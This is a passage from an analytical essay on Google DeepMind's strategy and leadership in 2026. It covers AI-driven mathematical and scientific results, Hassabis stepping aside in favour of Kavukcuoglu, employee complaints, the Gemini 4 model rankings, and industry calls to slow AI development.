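OpenAI's results in autumn 2026 are much stronger evidence. In October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 question about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies two other central conjectures, which makes it a good example of what Hassabis calls a root node problem. The same month OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The proof establishes that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the approximate answers from standard methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a very large class. OpenAI did not need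 to build a specialised system like AlphaFold for each conjecture.

However, mathematics suits such systems unusually well, because a conjecture defines exactly what would count as success and a proof checker can confirm an answer without a laboratory experiment. In biology, a model may propose an explanation in an hour, but scientists may then need a year to find out whether it is true.

Google introduced three of its own systems in the first half of 2025, a year before Kohli described the new strategy. The timing supports his account of a deliberate change.

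AlphaEvolve is a general method for problems whose answers a computer can score. A user first writes a program that grades candidate solutions. Gemini models then propose changes to a piece of code, the system runs and grades each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. Although the method is general, it still needs the clear objective that Hassabis looked for when he chose protein folding, and nobody can write a grading program for a question such as what causes Alzheimer's disease.

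Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. AlphaEvolve's discoveries included a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide and a change that shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. A specialised protein program could not have saved the company money in this way, which may be one reason Google's executives prefer general systems.

Several groups at Google built the AI co-scientist together on Gemini, for questions whose answers cannot be graded automatically. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language, and copies of the model suggest hypotheses from the published literature, criticise them, rank them through simulated debates and combine the best into new ones. In the best-known test, researchers at Imperial College London asked how certain fragments of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days the system proposed that the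 fragments take tails from different viruses, which the researchers had found after years of work but not yet published. An earlier paper by the same researchers already contained an important part of the answer, so the system's achievement was to connect scattered findings. That is valuable in fields where nobody can read everything, though humans had still done the experiments.

AlphaGenome, by contrast, follows the older approach. It is a specialised network that takes up to a million letters of DNA as input and predicts how changing one of them would affect the activity of nearby genes. In the first published tests, it matched or beat the best existing models on 24 of 26 measures of such effects. Google DeepMind built it from public experimental data, much as it had built AlphaFold, and a language model trained only on text about genes could not have made the same predictions. The most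 sensible version of Kohli's plan may be a general assistant that can choose when to use specialised tools like this one, but someone would still have to keep building those tools.

Kohli's strategy also makes catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic part of the scientific programme, because a scientific assistant built on Gemini can be only about as good as Gemini. This makes it hard to distinguish a planned change of scientific strategy from a surrender to commercial competition, since an engineer who improves Gemini's coding can honestly say that the work will help biologists. The strategy also exposes the scientists to Gemini's setbacks, and Gemini had many in the first eight months of 2026.

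### Who was running the lab

Hassabis told employees that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time "to focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role and that Hassabis had been spending much of his time "engaging externally". According to the two men, Hassabis would advise Kavukcuoglu on models and research and put more effort into Isomorphic Labs.

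The Information argued that the news did not mean much, because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab day to day while Hassabis was its public face. Hassabis came close to confirming this when he wrote that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, and had been "for a while". Kavukcuoglu's promotion in 2025 fits this account, as does an engineer's remark to Nolan that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis.

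Google DeepMind no longer has a chief executive, and Kavukcuoglu, who now leads it, is a senior vice-president of Google. His responsibilities include the development of Gemini, frontier AI research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and Google's tools for developers. The person who allocates the lab's researchers and computers now also has to make a consumer product succeed. Pichai did not say in his message who would oversee the lab's work on biology, fusion or materials. As chair, Hassabis, the best-known champion of that work, can recommend such projects but has the authority to order them only at Isomorphic Labs.

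Kavukcuoglu assured staff that the mission "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity does not change". He described his "primary focus" as the clearest possible path to delivering the "ambitious Gemini roadmap", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. He also asked for "absolute intention and velocity". Schein would have given more weight to Kavukcuoglu's stated focus than to his assurance about the mission.

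It is unclear how willingly Hassabis went. He had reportedly been unhappy with the lab's commercial turn in 2024, and a job that combines science, AGI policy and drug discovery fits the interests he has described. But he left the post while the lab's main model was months late. No one has published evidence that Pichai forced him out. Alphabet's shares fell by 4% to 5% on the news, but investors learned of Dean's exit at the same time, so the fall is a poor measure of their view of Hassabis.

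Explaining why he left Google after 27 years, Dean told the New York Times that an independent company might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". He apparently thought that automating scientific research, which is also Kohli's aim, would be easier outside Google.

### What employees said and how Google replied

Nolan spoke to three current employees and one former employee of the lab that August. They did not give their names, and Google answered most of their complaints.

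| Employees' account | Google's reply |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines, and the company had neglected coding | The model was in testing. Google needed to improve at coding and at agents, and teams were concentrating on both |
| One engineer had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time, and the constant pressure was burning people out | AI is intensely competitive, and some researchers had said publicly that they were excited about their work |
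| Hassabis was absent, and one engineer had never seen him walk around the Gemini area | He was frequently in the London office, covered both time zones and regularly visited California |
| Power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View | It was not. Much of the leadership would stay in London, and the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy |
| Competitors' offers, frustration and burnout were driving people away | Talent moves regularly between technology companies |

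Google did not dispute the delays. At its conference in May, it promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, then missed that target and another in mid-July. Meanwhile, it released smaller Flash models. Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that the best of these ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

Employees disagree about the cause. Nolan's engineers blamed the neglect of coding, while some of Axios' sources inside the company blamed low morale. Each problem could easily have made the other worse.

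In its reply about the working week, Google did not deny that people worked 60 hours, and Brin had recommended that number in writing. Its answer about Hassabis is compatible with the complaint, since a chief executive can be in the building without visiting the people who build the main product. He was also running Isomorphic Labs and, by Pichai's account, spending a great deal of time with outsiders. The former employee called Hassabis "known but not seen", and the engineer compared him unfavourably with Brin, who was "incredibly hands-on".

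Whether power has moved to California is disputed, and the answer depends on what counts as power. Hassabis still works in London, but Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View and reports to Pichai. One engineer called the reorganisation a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Others were upset at losing some of their separation from Alphabet and their identity as DeepMind. Google's promise of research autonomy is the most important part of its reply, but outsiders will be able to judge it only when an expensive scientific project competes with Gemini for computers.

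Four anonymous people are too few to represent a laboratory of thousands, and unhappy employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Staff departures are better evidence of discontent, though they don't show its cause. Industry analyses cited by The Next Web suggest that nearly eleven engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way. Google tried to keep staff with large bonuses and share grants.

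### Gemini 4

Google's position improved quickly that autumn. Artificial Analysis ranked three of the new models on release, using a general index that combines several tests.

| Date | Model | General index | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Close behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a test of agents |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | First | Second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
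| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Third, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Level with Anthropic's best |

Argon was Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months, so the company had still not released Gemini 3.5 Pro. It returned Google to the top three labs, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It scored 57% on a test in which agents carry out tasks through the command line, compared with about 4% for Google's previous large model. When Argon could not answer a question correctly, it gave a false answer 15% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra, although Argon answered fewer questions correctly. Scientists need a model that avoids false answers more than most users do, and in 2023 Hassabis had worried about such answers in medicine.

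Carbon took first place largely because of its results in reasoning, knowledge and scientific tasks (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Like Argon, it was available only to selected users at first. Neon then scored one point higher than Carbon but came third, because OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the intervening three weeks.

Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) promoted the model for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. In independent results reported in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon did about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, for roughly half the price per task. Google had largely closed the gap that had led it to create Code Strike.

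Other rankings put the same models in a different order. Arena's text ranking, the successor to the LMArena ranking, is based on blind votes. On 22 November Carbon led it with 1528 points, followed by Argon with 1520 and Neon with 1512. By Arena's scoring formula, the 16-point gap between Carbon and Neon means that voters would prefer Carbon about 52% of the time. But in Arena's ranking of agents, Claude Fable 5.2 came first, Neon second, Carbon fourth and Argon eleventh, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*.

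The recovery does not show that the August reorganisation worked. Google had begun training Gemini 4 before the reorganisation, and Argon appeared only eight weeks after it. Since Kavukcuoglu was already in charge of most of this work, he probably deserves some credit for the recovery and some blame for the delays.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies should develop their models more slowly. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it within hours. That evening Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct", as quoted in Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

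This was consistent with his earlier views. An agreement among the leading labs is the obvious way out of the prisoners' dilemma he had described, and it resembles the shared, CERN-like project he had wanted. The agreement was incomplete because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejected a coordinated slowdown, and nobody had secured China's cooperation.

Earlier in the year, Hassabis had proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for dangers to national security. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, and thought the industry would probably have to pay for it so that it could attract good enough people, according to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. The proposal was a change for Hassabis, who had come to doubt that an ethics board would do the right thing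 under pressure. A body funded by AI companies could face the same pressure, although it would not answer to Google alone.

Google released Argon 18 days after Hassabis's post and three more models by 18 November. This schedule showed no visible sign of restraint, but it was not necessarily hypocritical. Altman said that pacing would still allow rapid progress, and a company can release several versions of a model without making its most capable systems much stronger. Amodei had also asked the leading labs to give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. Huamani names Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies that had committed to this, and does not mention Google.

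As chair, Hassabis is freer to argue for a slowdown than he was as the head of a lab with a late model, but Kavukcuoglu and Pichai now decide whether to delay Gemini.

### Which founding habits remain

Some of the lab's early ways of working have survived. Managers still gather a small group of strong researchers around an urgent goal, and Code Strike's name recalls the strike teams of 2016. But Hassabis picked Go in those years because it would test his ideas about intelligence, whereas Anthropic's success determined what Code Strike had to work on.

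Google DeepMind also continues to give away AlphaFold's predictions. EMBL, which runs the database with the lab, describes a continued partnership and a major update to match the latest catalogue of protein sequences. Providing the predictions costs Google little, but scientists who rely on the database would notice at once if Google stopped. The lab also continues specialised scientific work in genomics, fusion and enzymes.

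Kavukcuoglu, the lab's new head, belongs to its early culture as much as anyone still there. He started its deep learning team and helped build DQN, so he knows from experience what the lab gained by being patient with a program that at first could not win a point at Pong.

That patience also kept the AlphaFold team going when its progress stalled. There is less evidence of it in 2026 than of the lab's other habits. In the autumn, the Gemini teams released four models in seven weeks. The lab may still be as patient with its scientists, but it has published too little about how it now reviews their projects for outsiders to know.
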